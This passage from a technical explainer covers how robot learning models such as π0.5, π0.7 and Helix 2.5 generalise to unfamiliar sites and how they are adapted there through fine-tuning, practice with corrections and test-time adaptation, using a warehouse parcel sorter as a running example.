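The spread matters because each customer has one building, where the success rate may differ from the average across the eight places. But each place had only five trials. Even if the true success rate were 85% everywhere, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 16 points between places. The standard deviation for pouring water was 19.4 points, which is too close to 16 to show whether some places really were harder than others.

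These results also depended on varied data from outside the demonstrations. The policy's visual encoder was first trained on a large collection of ordinary images. On the pouring task, this version scored 0.90, while a version whose encoder was trained only on the demonstrations scored 0.03. The study varied the places and the objects within a category, but not the camera or the arm. It is therefore evidence of predictable gains for some of the changes at warehouse B, but not for others.

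### Separating robustness from general improvement

A model can do better at a new site simply because it is better everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined a measure that removes this effect. They plotted the source and target accuracy of many ordinary models and fitted a curve $g$ that predicts target accuracy from source accuracy. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

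$$\rho(f) = A_q(f) - g\big(A_p(f)\big)$$

Here $A_p(f)$ and $A_q(f)$ are the accuracy of model $f$ at the source and the target. Suppose ordinary sorters with 90% accuracy at warehouse A tend to get 75% at B, and those with 95% at A tend to get 84%. A new sorter with 95% at A and 88% at B is 13 points more accurate at B than the typical sorter with 90% at A. Its higher accuracy at A predicts nine of those points, so its effective robustness is the remaining four.

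Taori and colleagues compared 204 image classifiers and found that most methods designed to make models robust gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts, such as freshly collected photographs. Training on larger and more varied datasets sometimes improved effective robustness, but a large gap between source and target accuracy remained. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that source accuracy closely predicts target accuracy across many models and datasets. It also found exceptions, including the tumour-detection task in WILDS, where models with similar scores at familiar hospitals differed widely at a new one.

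Running hundreds of policies on a real arm to fit such a curve would be very expensive. It is cheaper to compare the policy with one that trained at the test site, and the difference in their performance estimates how much the unfamiliar surroundings reduce performance.

### Borrowing variety from other robots and the web

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for a wheeled robot with two arms. The training data included about 400 hours of such robots doing housework in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase came from other sources. These included arms fixed to tables in a wider range of homes, laboratory robots, and captioned images and questions from the web.

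The model can use such different sources because it divides each decision in two. Given an observation $o$ and an instruction $\ell$ such as "clean the bedroom", it first writes a smaller step $\hat\ell$, such as "pick up the pillow", and then chooses a chunk of actions $a$ for that step:

$$\pi(a, \hat\ell \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat\ell)\;\pi(\hat\ell \mid o, \ell)$$

Web images can help a robot's model choose a sensible step, even though they contain no robot movements, and data from other robot arms can help it carry out that step.

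To isolate the effect of variety, the researchers trained versions of the model on equal amounts of household data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally improved with more locations. The version with 104 locations did about as well as one whose training data included the test homes. Both did much worse when the researchers removed the other sources of data, so even data from the test homes didn't make up for the loss of broad pretraining.

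Physical Intelligence's post *π0.5* (2025) describes a test in which the robot had to pick a named object out of five and put it away. On kinds of object absent from the robot data, the full model succeeded 94% of the time. A version trained without the web data succeeded 74% of the time, and one trained without the data from fixed arms in many homes succeeded 31% of the time. That last version chose the right object in only 33% of trials, not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

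Black and colleagues also tested the robot in three real homes, with ten trials per task, and it performed about as well as in the mock ones. The tasks were in the training data, and the scoring gave credit for partial success, so a robot that picked up all four dishes but dropped every one beside the sink would score 50%. Some failures persisted in particular homes, such as those with unfamiliar drawer handles or cabinets that were physically hard to open. The robot's arm sometimes blocked its camera's view of a spill, and the robot sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly. The model matched one trained in the test homes, which shows that new surroundings reduced performance little but doesn't show that either model was reliable.

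### Old skills on a new arm

π0.7 uses an even wider range of data, including failed attempts and recordings of earlier models at work. Adding poor examples could teach the robot poor habits, so Ai and colleagues attached notes on speed, quality and mistakes to the training examples. In use, they ask for fast, high-quality work without mistakes. To test the notes, they trained versions on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of their laundry-folding data. With notes, performance kept improving as they added worse data. Without them, it could decline, so more data doesn't guarantee better results.

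Another experiment tested the effect of data variety separately from quantity. Removing the 20% of the data with the most varied tasks lowered success on short, unfamiliar tasks much more than removing a random 20%. This is more direct evidence that variety matters than a comparison between a large dataset and a small one.

π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, the UR5e, in 80% of trials, although its training data contained no laundry folding with these arms. Ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience but had also never folded shirts with this pair of arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time on their first attempts. The policy often gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms, whereas operators of the original robot had tilted the gripper.

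The training data included UR5e arms doing other jobs and lighter arms folding shirts, so the test combined an arm and a task that had each appeared in training. The human operators in the comparison were beginners on this equipment and would presumably improve with practice. Even so, the result is encouraging for a supplier whose customer has a different model of arm, as long as that arm appears somewhere in the training data.

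Ai and colleagues also report that π0.7 performed about as well as separately fine-tuned models at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. But its training data included recordings of those fine-tuned models doing these tasks, and a version trained without such recordings did worse, so its performance depended partly on other models having been fine-tuned first.

### Whether the air fryer was a new task

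*π0.7* (2026), a post by Physical Intelligence, describes a test that led to a dispute about what counts as generalisation. The company asked a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which it had collected no demonstrations. The robot completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, such as opening the drawer and picking up the potato. That coaching was a form of adaptation, because the person was supplying information about the task.

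The company searched its training data for the source of this ability and found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, and material from DROID, a public dataset. It described these as "quite different" from what its robot did, and took the result as a sign that the model recombines skills. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* objects that the DROID clip shows an arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to the test apart from the object and the robot.

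The clip weakens the claim that the task was new, but it doesn't show that the model replayed a recording. The clip shows a different robot, so copying its joint movements would not have worked. Retraining the model without the air fryer clips would be a better test. If the coached robot still succeeded, recall of those clips couldn't explain it. According to The Decoder, Physical Intelligence concedes that with so much data it can hardly establish which tasks are truly new, and argues that the difference doesn't matter in practice.

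How π0.7 generalizes affects how well a customer can predict what else the robot can do. If it needs a close match in its training data, its success at warehouse B depends on whether that data happens to include similar parcels, which the customer can't check. If it recombines skills more freely, separate successes with bags and with a tilted camera would be better evidence that it can handle bags when the camera is tilted.

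### Thirty unfamiliar homes

The largest of these tests in unfamiliar homes involved Helix 2.5, a model for humanoid robots that Figure presented on 17 September 2026 (Bernard, 2026, *Ce robot a fait le ménage dans des dizaines de maison*). The robot worked in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had three tasks: tidying a living room, folding towels and putting them away, and making a bed. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, Figure kept all 30 homes out of the training data and, for each task, used the same version of the model in every home.

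An attempt counted as a success only if the robot put every toy (there were about 15) in the basket, folded and put away every towel, or made the bed completely. Levi's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports 237 successes in 420 attempts, or 56%. An otherwise comparable model without pretraining on human behaviour succeeded in 8.3% of attempts according to Levi, and 9% according to Gulf News. These results all come from Figure, and no independent reviewers have checked them.

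When an attempt counts as a success only if every step succeeds, the success rate can be low even for a robot that does each step well. If a robot had to pick up 15 toys and had an independent 96% chance of picking up each one, it would clear the room in only 54% of attempts. The 56% is therefore not comparable with π0.5's scores, which included partial credit.

Helix 2.5 was tested zero-shot on new homes and objects, but not on new tasks, because Figure had fine-tuned it on toys, towels and beds in other places. For the sorting robot, a similar test would be a move to a new building with unfamiliar parcels but the same job and the same robot. The Helix test gives no evidence about a new sorting rule or a different make of arm.

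The comparison with the model trained from scratch is strong evidence that the pretraining helped, because both models were tested on the same demanding tasks. But unlike the experiment with 20% of π0.7's data, it doesn't separate the effect of the pretraining data's variety from the effect of its quantity.

### What variety costs

Figure's pretraining data come from people who record everyday activities with a phone app or a wearable camera. Levi reports Figure's claim that more than 86,000 people take part each week and that the collection grows by about 35 minutes of video every second. That would be about 50,000 hours a day, compared with 400 hours of mobile-robot data for π0.5. Video of people is cheaper to collect than demonstrations on a robot, and Figure says in *Project Go-Big* that it taught a robot to navigate cluttered homes from such video alone. But the robot still needed further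 training on separate data for the three tasks in the 30 homes.

Housework is also easier to record than parcel sorting, because millions of people do it at home and can film themselves. A company that sorts parcels would need permission to record at its customers' sites, and a video of human hands shows little about how a suction cup seals on a wrinkled bag. The afternoon of work in the scaling study achieved only about 90% success. By the study's fitted curve, raising the mouse score from about 0.93 to 0.99 would take 37 times as many places.

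### How high a success rate is enough

Whether a given success rate is useful depends on the cost of failure. Suppose each success saves the staff $s$ seconds and each failure costs them $c$ seconds. A robot with success rate $p$ saves time overall if

$$p\,s > (1-p)\,c, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{c}{s+c}$$

If making a bed takes a person four minutes and undoing the robot's failed attempt takes one, the robot saves time on average at any success rate above 20%. At 56%, it would save about 1.8 minutes per bed. Such a robot could be useful at home if it is cheap enough and its failures are harmless.

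The sorting line tolerates fewer failures. If a successful pick saves a worker five seconds and a failure takes a minute to clear, the robot needs a success rate above 92% to save time overall. At 90%, it would add about 1.5 seconds of work per parcel. At the 96.2% that Amazon's Robin robots achieved, it would save about 2.5 seconds. If success rose along the same curve as the mouse scores, getting from 90% to 96.2% just by training at more sites would take six or seven times as many sites.

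Success rate is also only part of the decision. Epoch AI, a research institute, assesses robots on reliability, speed relative to a person, cost and operating constraints, and how well they transfer to new environments. It notes that the large majority of industrial robots in use still follow scripted routines or have a person steering them.

Broad training can make a robot useful on its first day in a new place, but the success rates so far are better suited to jobs where some failures are acceptable than to a fast sorting line. Once a model's success rate is near 90%, collecting data at warehouse B may be cheaper than visiting hundreds of other warehouses. Physical Intelligence now offers both broadly trained models and a way to adapt them. In October 2026, it announced a trial service through which customers can upload their own data and fine-tune its latest models for their own robots.

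## Adapting from a few labelled examples or demonstrations

An installer at warehouse B might have 200 labelled pictures of plastic bags and an afternoon of demonstrations. That is far too little data to train a sorting robot from scratch, but it may be enough to fine-tune one that already works at warehouse A. The result depends on which parts of the model the installer changes and on what is new at B, since adapting to a tilted camera can take much less data than learning an unfamiliar task.

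### Why a few examples can be enough

Fine-tuning repeats one short cycle. A program runs the pretrained model on a few examples from the target and scores its answers with a loss function $L$. It then works out how a tiny change in each weight (the adjustable numbers inside the model) would change the loss, and moves the weights $\theta$ a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

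The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step. Training from scratch follows the same rule but starts from random weights.

Fine-tuning needs fewer examples than training from scratch because the pretrained model already computes useful features, which are numbers that summarise a picture. A simple model is $f(x) = v^\top g(x)$, where $g$ turns the picture into $k$ features and the last layer $v$, called the head, combines them into an answer. If the features suit the new site, only the $k$ numbers in $v$ have to change.

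Suppose the model predicts how far to press the suction cup into a bag, and the labels contain random errors with variance $\sigma^2$. Fitting $k$ numbers to $n$ examples by least squares adds roughly $\sigma^2 k/n$ to the average squared error. With 20 features and 200 examples, that is 10% of $\sigma^2$. A linear model fitted directly to 10,000 pixels would have 10,000 numbers to fit. Infinitely many combinations would match all 200 examples exactly, so there would be no way to tell from the examples which one would work on the next bag.

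The saving disappears if the features leave out something that matters at the new site. If nothing in $g$ varies with how full a bag is, no head can take fullness into account, and the installer has to change deeper layers too.

### How much of the model to change

One matrix in π0.5's language model turns 2,048 numbers into 16,384, so it has about 33.6 million weights. The main fine-tuning methods differ in how many of these weights they train.

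| Method | What training changes | Numbers trained for this matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Every layer | 33,554,432 |
| Last layer only | The head | 0 |
| Surgical fine-tuning | A few chosen layers | 33,554,432 if chosen, otherwise 0 |
| Low-rank adapter, rank 16 | Two small matrices added to this one | 294,912 |

Training only the last layer takes the least compute of these methods. For example, a last layer that turned 2,048 features into a seven-number arm action would have 14,336 weights to train.

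A low-rank adapter, usually called LoRA, leaves the original matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $A$ reduces the 2,048 inputs to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands those into 16,384 corrections. The adapter has $r(2{,}048 + 16{,}384)$ weights, which for $r = 16$ is 0.9% of the number in the original matrix. At that size, the correction can depend on only 16 combinations of the inputs. That is enough if the new site requires a simple change, such as compensating for a colour cast, but may not be if it requires many unrelated ones.

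Surgical fine-tuning trains some layers in full and freezes the rest. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested it on seven real-world data tasks with three types of shift. Training a well-chosen subset of layers matched or beat the usual approaches, and the best subset depended on the type of shift. For corrupted images, the best subset was the first few layers. This makes sense because blur or noise changes how the picture looks, and once the early layers correct for that, the later layers should work as before. By the same reasoning, an installer would start with the early layers for warehouse B's camera and with the head for a new set of sorting categories. When several things change at once, someone has to compare different subsets on labelled examples from B held out from training, which leaves fewer examples to train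 on when the dataset is already small.

### How fine-tuning damages what it doesn't practise

Full fine-tuning can make a model better on data like its training examples but worse on data that differs from them. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares full fine-tuning with training only the head on ten image datasets, each with a shifted test set. On average, full fine-tuning was more accurate on familiar data (85% against 83%) but less accurate on shifted data (59% against 66%).

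A model with three weights is enough to show the cause. Suppose the right suction setting is $y = x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ measures a parcel's weight and $x_2$ the roughness of its surface, each on a suitable scale. The model computes

$$f(x) = v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2)$$

The pretrained model has the right feature, so $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and its new head $v$ starts at 0. Every parcel in the fine-tuning data is smooth, so $x_2 = 0$.

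Training the head alone raises $v$ to 1. The model is then right for rough parcels too, even though the data contained none. Full fine-tuning changes $v$ and $b_1$ together until their product is 1. The weight $b_2$ stays at 1 because it has no effect on the loss when $x_2$ is always 0. With very small steps, $b_1^2 - v^2$ stays at its starting value of 1, so training ends with $b_1 \approx 1.27$ and $v \approx 0.79$. The model now gets every smooth parcel right, but its allowance for roughness is 21% too small. Stopping early would make the allowance even smaller, because $v$ climbs from 0 to 0.79.

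Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks and recommend training the head first, then fine-tuning everything. In the example, $v$ is already 1 when the second stage begins, so there is no error left to correct and $b_1$ doesn't move. On the ten datasets, this two-stage method beat full fine-tuning by about one point on familiar data and ten points on shifted data. It also changed the features 10 to 100 times less.

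The remedy depends on the pretrained features being worth protecting. Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning could beat head-only training on shifted data when the features were poorer or the two datasets were very similar. They tested classifiers, not robot arms, so their results are better evidence for the general warning than for any particular figure for a sorting robot.

### Forgetting in a fleet with many customers

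Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when training on new data overwrites the weights they depend on. It may not matter to a customer with one warehouse and a stable mix of parcels. But when a supplier runs the same model at many sites, improving it for one site can make it worse overall.

If 100 warehouses each handle 10,000 parcels a day, an update trained on B's bags that raises B's success rate from 90% to 96% prevents 600 failures a day there. But if it also lowers the success rate at each of the other 99 sites by 0.1 points, those sites together have 990 more failures a day. A drop of 0.1 points is far too small to detect in a short trial, so the supplier might blame the extra failures on bad luck or dirty lenses.

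Giving each site its own fine-tuned copy avoids this. At two bytes per weight, a full copy of a seven-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, while an adapter with five million parameters takes 10 megabytes, so the supplier can keep one shared model and a small adapter for each of hundreds of sites. However, what the robot learns about bags at B then doesn't help at warehouse C. An adapter also works only with the model it was trained with, so if the supplier replaces the shared model, it has to refit every adapter, and to do that it must have kept the examples from every site.

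The other option is to retrain one shared model on data from all sites. The model can then apply what it learned from one site's data at the others, but it must be tested again at every site after each retraining, and some customers may not allow their recordings to leave the building.

### Training a model to be easy to fine-tune

Ordinary pretraining looks for weights that work well as they are. Meta-learning looks for weights that work well after a little fine-tuning. In 2017 Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine proposed a well-known version, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). If $L_i$ is the loss on training task $i$, MAML takes a trial step of fine-tuning on each task and minimises the total loss after that step:

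$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)\big)$$

The best starting point for fine-tuning can be a model that performs badly before it is fine-tuned. Take a model with a single weight $\theta$ and two sites with losses $L_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$ and $L_2 = \tfrac{9}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$. Ordinary training minimises the sum of these losses and chooses $\theta = 0.9$, where the total is 0.45. MAML minimises the total after one step of fine-tuning at each site. With a step size of $\alpha = 0.1$, it chooses $\theta = 0.1$, where the total before fine-tuning is 3.65. After that step, the total is 0.33 for ordinary training and 0.04 for MAML. The second site's loss is so steep that one step removes most of the error there, so MAML can start close to the first site's optimum, $\theta = 0$.

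For large robot models, developers now seem to rely mostly on broad ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning, as Physical Intelligence does. One reason is that MAML has to calculate how each trial step depends on the starting weights, which takes a lot of computation when there are billions of them. This change in practice doesn't prove that MAML would do worse with the same data and computing power. Newer work on cameras still uses MAML's central idea, that a good model may need only a small adjustment.

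### Recalibrating for a new camera from one demonstration

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, investigated which part of a vision-language-action model fails when the camera is moved. They divided π0.5 into a visual encoder, which represents where things are, and the rest, which produces the robot's actions. They concluded that the encoder's output drifts while the rest of the model still works, so correcting that output should restore the robot's skill.

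To test this, they froze the whole model and added the smallest correction they could. The encoder describes each image patch with a row of 2,048 numbers. If $F$ stands for these rows, the correction multiplies each of the 2,048 features by its own factor and adds an offset:

$$\hat F = (1 + \gamma) \odot F + \beta$$

The symbol $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication. Training adjusts only $\gamma$ and $\beta$, 4,096 numbers in total, using one human demonstration of each task seen from the new camera position. A second version instead puts low-rank adapters inside the encoder. The table gives average success on simulated LIBERO tasks seen from new viewpoints.

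| Policy | Numbers trained on the new view | Success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, unadapted | None | 48.5% |
| π0.5, scaling and offset | 4,096 | 87.1% |
| π0.5, adapters in the visual encoder | 4.7 million | 90.8% |
| π0.5, larger LoRA baseline | 467 million | 90.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on LIBERO-Plus | None | 65.2% |

The first correction is the best evidence for the diagnosis. It treats every patch of the image alike, so it can't move information from one place in the picture to another. It can only strengthen some features and weaken others. It recovered most of the lost performance, so the information the policy needed must still have been in the encoder's output.

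Where the trained numbers were placed in the model mattered more than how many there were. Another method, which added 131,000 trainable numbers as inputs alongside the image and instruction, scored 75.1% across four kinds of visual change, below the unadapted model's 83.6%. The half-point difference between the two LoRA-type methods is too small to mean much with 50 trials per task. The hundredfold reduction also depends on an unusually large baseline. A rank-16 adapter on the matrix in the worked example, repeated in all 18 layers of the language model, would need only 5.3 million numbers.

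OpenVLA-OFT, trained on the varied camera angles of LIBERO-Plus, fell from a score of 88.1% under small camera shifts to 42.1% under large ones. π0.5 with adapters in its encoder fell only from 94.6% to 87.9%. The two policies start from different models, so part of the gap may not come from adaptation. Still, when the installer knows the camera's new position, one demonstration per task from that position seems more useful than thousands from other angles.

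Li and colleagues also offer a mathematical justification, but it is weaker than their experiment. They assume that the policy's choice of actions changes by at most a constant times the change in the visual features. If a correction brings the target features close to the average source feature, the policy acts almost as it would on that average. But setting $\gamma = -1$ and $\beta$ to the average satisfies this condition perfectly while erasing everything in the picture, so the bound can't explain why the adapted robot succeeds.

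On a real arm, the researchers adapted the encoder with one demonstration from a new viewpoint and tried five tasks, including stacking blocks and closing a microwave door. They report consistent success but give no success rates. The simulated policies also had a wrist camera, whose view did not change. A sorter whose only camera hangs above the belt might recover less of its lost performance.

### A pharmacy robot that trained on each new item

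Adapting a robot to new goods can take far more data than adapting it to a new camera, because the robot may have to learn a new way of gripping. Understanding AI (2026) describes a robot from the Chinese company Galbot that its writer saw in a pharmaceutical warehouse in May 2026, moving boxes from a shelf to a chute. Whenever the warehouse added a product, Galbot had to train the robot to pick it up.

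This requirement takes more time to meet as the range of goods grows. A Beijing pharmacy with a Galbot robot stocks 5,000 products, according to AFPBB News' *中国初の医薬品販売エンボディドAIロボット 北京に登場*. At ten minutes of training work per product, the full range would take 833 hours. Replacing 2% of the products each month would add almost 17 hours a month.

Companies also claim the opposite. DoNews' *银河通用Galbot持证卖药，人形机器人解锁医药零售场景*, a column from November 2026, presents Galbot's simulation training as transferring directly to real medicine boxes. Geekplus (2026), another Chinese robot maker, advertises an arm that picks new warehouse items without training on each one. The accounts of Galbot need not conflict, because the company may have improved its system after May or may use different systems at different sites. A customer can easily check by bringing 20 products of its own choice to the demonstration.

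### Eight hours to learn a sock

Demonstrations remain the usual source of data for tasks that no robot has done before. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 challenges for humanoid robots, such as using a key and making a peanut butter sandwich. Less than four months later, Physical Intelligence had shown robots doing ten of them. Holson had expected some of the tasks to need force sensors. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* quotes him as saying he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras alone.

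Physical Intelligence fine-tuned a model based on π0.6 for each task, using under nine hours of data for most of them. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the robots had an average success rate of 52% and completed 72% of the steps on average. The model for turning a sock inside out trained on 176 successful demonstrations, or about eight hours of data, according to Understanding AI. The robots took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks.

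Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model with no robot pretraining. That model succeeded at none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress. The company ran and scored both tests itself, but the gap is large enough to support its main point that a few hours of demonstrations work only if the model has already been trained on much broader robot experience.

High reliability can take far more data. Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that folds a random T-shirt successfully 90% of the time. For this, the AI company collected about 131 hours of demonstrations on eight robot setups and used over 5,000 hours of processor time. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison with the sock, but together they suggest that a customer who hears "it learned in eight hours" should ask for the success rate and the speed, because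 the claim means little without them.

The same caution applies to Physical Intelligence's service for fine-tuning its models on customers' data. The company's announcement, *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), describes a loop in which customers collect demonstrations, fine-tune, test the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next. Almond, a partner that builds two-armed robots, used the service for four days, and its robot then removed rough edges from spacers that go into robots of the same kind. The four-day figure comes from Physical Intelligence, and the announcement does not give a success rate, the number of demonstrations or the amount of staff time.

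Most of the early users ran their models on remote computers and sent the actions back over the internet, and some had trouble with their network connections. With the same setup at warehouse B, sorting would depend on the customer's internet connection.

### Learning from attempts and corrections

A robot that perfectly copies a person's demonstrations still won't work faster than the person or avoid mistakes the person never had to correct. DAgger addresses the second limit by collecting corrections where the robot goes wrong. Recap, a method introduced in *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), also learns from the robot's unaided attempts, including failed ones. Recap is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by acting and receiving a score for the result.

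After initial fine-tuning on demonstrations, the robot tries the task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes takes over the controls to correct a mistake. Each step before the end subtracts one point from the score, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. A second network, the value function $V$, learns to predict the remaining score from the camera images. For an attempt that will succeed, the remaining score is roughly minus the number of steps left.

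The advantage of an action at step $t$ measures whether the next $N$ steps went better than the value function expected:

$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $r_i$ is the score for step $i$ and $o_t$ is what the robot observes. Suppose the value function predicts 200 more steps to finish folding a box. If it predicts 130 more after the robot has taken 50, the advantage is $-50 - 130 + 200 = 20$, so the robot has saved 20 steps. If the cardboard slips and the prediction is 190 instead, the advantage is −40.

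Recap labels each action positive or negative, depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task. It labels human corrections positive. The policy trains on all the data with these labels as an extra input, and the label is always set to positive during deployment. Bad attempts are useful for training because the label distinguishes them from good ones. Written notes served a similar purpose when π0.7 trained on poor laundry folding.

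Compared with the same model after demonstrations alone, practice more than doubled successful completions per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate on both. The success rate exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry, which the researchers scored on one of the hardest items, a button-up shirt. The robots also made espresso for 13 hours straight and assembled boxes for use in a factory. The company again ran these tests itself.

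The amount of practice varied with the task. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts, without corrections, raised the number of items folded per hour by 50%. Box assembly took two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. The completion rate for boxes fell after the first round and reached twice its starting level only after the second, so a customer who stopped halfway would have had a slower robot than at the start. The box practice would have taken 320 robot-hours if all 1,920 attempts had lasted the full ten minutes allowed.

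People also had to judge the attempts, reset the scene and make the corrections. Amin and colleagues note that even experts can't correct a moving robot with consistent quality, and that corrections do little to make it faster. The method explores mostly through small random variations, so it needs a starting policy that already does something sensible. It also learns in batches, though in March 2026 Physical Intelligence presented a faster method that learns online, during practice.

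Each round of Recap fine-tunes the original pretrained model on all the data collected for the task, instead of continuing from the previous round's model. This limits the drift that can build up over successive rounds, but the result is still a specialist for one task, so a supplier with many customers would need to store and test many specialists.

Parcel sorting suits this kind of practice better than laundry does. A pick lasts seconds, the belt brings the next parcel without anyone resetting the scene, and a pressure sensor can record whether the suction cup held. At ten seconds each, 1,920 picks would take just over five hours. However, the sensor doesn't detect whether a fragile parcel went to the staffed bench, so practice scored only by successful picks would make the robot faster without correcting where it sends fragile parcels.

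## Adapting without labels while the model is in use

Labels, demonstrations and corrections all take people's time, but the robot's camera at warehouse B collects unlabelled pictures of thousands of parcels a day during normal work. Test-time adaptation uses unlabelled inputs like these to adjust a model during use. It can correct for some sensor changes after a few dozen pictures, but it can't learn a new sorting rule that isn't visible in the pictures, and it can make a working model worse.

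### Re-estimating the averages inside the network

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which put each internal feature on a standard scale. If $z$ is a feature's value, the layer computes

$$\bar z = \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad z' = \gamma \bar z + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and an offset learned in training. A network normally keeps using the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ of its training data. The simplest kind of test-time adaptation replaces them with values computed from recent target inputs.

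Suppose a feature is about −2 for boxes and +2 for bags, and the next layer treats anything above 0 as a bag. With equal numbers of each, the mean is 0. A brighter camera then adds 2 to every value, so boxes move to 0, bags to 4 and the mean to 2. Subtracting the new mean puts boxes back at −2 and bags back at +2, so the next layer classifies both as it did before.

The mean would also move from 0 to 2 if the camera stayed the same but every parcel were now a bag. Subtracting 2 would then put the bags near 0, and the model would classify about half of them as boxes. Dividing by the new, much smaller standard deviation would magnify random differences between bags, so the model could make these errors with high confidence. A smaller change in the mix of parcels does less harm. With 70% bags, the mean is 0.8, and subtracting it leaves boxes at −2.8 and bags at 1.2, still on the correct sides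 of 0.

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) tested this step on small photographs of ten kinds of object, badly degraded by noise, blur, fog and similar effects. The step cut the error rate from 40.8% to 17.3%. The degraded photographs contained the same mix of objects as the originals, so the test resembles the example of the brighter camera, not that of the delivery of bags.

### Making the model more certain

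Tent, the method that gives the paper its name, adds a second step, which reduces the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the possible answers. If $p_c$ is the probability of answer $c$, then

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

A 60/40 prediction has an entropy of 0.67, a 90/10 prediction has 0.33, and a completely certain one has 0. With two possible answers, let $p$ be the probability of the first and $s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ the score behind it. The effect of the score on the entropy is

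$$\frac{dH}{ds} = -s\,p\,(1-p)$$

Lowering the entropy therefore raises $s$ when $s$ is positive and lowers it when $s$ is negative. A 60/40 guess in favour of chute one moves towards certainty whether or not the parcel belongs there, because the formula doesn't include the correct answer.

This can still improve accuracy because all the predictions depend on the same weights. By the formula, a 90/10 prediction has about twice as much influence on the score as a 60/40 one. If the more confident predictions are mostly right, adjusting the weights to fit them may also correct some of the less confident ones. Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026), in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation*, explain that this assumes inputs form clusters, with the same answer throughout each cluster and few inputs in between. Lowering the entropy then moves the model's decision boundary into the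 gaps between clusters, if the boundary is nearly right to begin with.

For each batch of inputs, Tent recalculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$, makes predictions, and calculates how $\gamma$ and $\beta$ affect the entropy of those predictions. It then adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which make up less than 1% of the model's weights, before the next batch. The correction that restored π0.5's performance under a new camera angle also consisted of scales and offsets, but in that case a human demonstration supplied the right actions.

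On the degraded photographs, the entropy step lowered the error rate further, from 17.3% to 14.3%. Wang and colleagues also tested Tent on handwritten digits with a model trained on photographs of house numbers, and it cut the error rate from 18.2% to 10.0%. When they swapped the training and test data, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. Tent makes a model more certain of its predictions, which is unlikely to help when most of them are wrong.

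A model can also reach zero entropy by giving the same answer to every input, which researchers call model collapse. For example, a sorter could minimize Tent's objective by sending every parcel to chute one with complete certainty.

Later methods try to prevent this. EATA skips inputs with high entropy because, according to *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), its developers found that adapting on them can hurt performance. SHOT rewards the model for making each prediction certain while spreading its predictions across the classes over a batch (Niu, Chen and colleagues, *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, 2026). But if the next 64 parcels all belong in the same chute, rewarding variety penalises the right answers.

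### Practising on a task that needs no labels

Another approach gives the model a second task whose answers a program can generate. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) rotated each picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the network to predict the angle. This task and the main one share the network's early layers but have separate final layers.

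When a new picture arrives, the program makes several altered copies, rotates them, and adjusts the shared early layers to predict the rotations better. The network then uses the adjusted layers to name the object. In the single-picture version, the program adjusts the layers ten times for each picture, then restores the original weights. In the online version, it adjusts them once per picture and keeps the change.

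On degraded photographs, the online version often lowered the error rate by more than ten percentage points compared with a network that was trained on both tasks but not updated during use. It never raised the error rate by more than 0.2 points. On undamaged photographs, updating the network did not raise the error rate.

A small adjustment helps if both tasks call for changing the shared weights in similar directions. If $g_m$ is the gradient of the main task's loss $L_m$, $g_s$ is that of the side task, and $\eta$ is the step size, then

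$$L_m(\theta - \eta g_s) \approx L_m(\theta) - \eta\, g_m \cdot g_s$$

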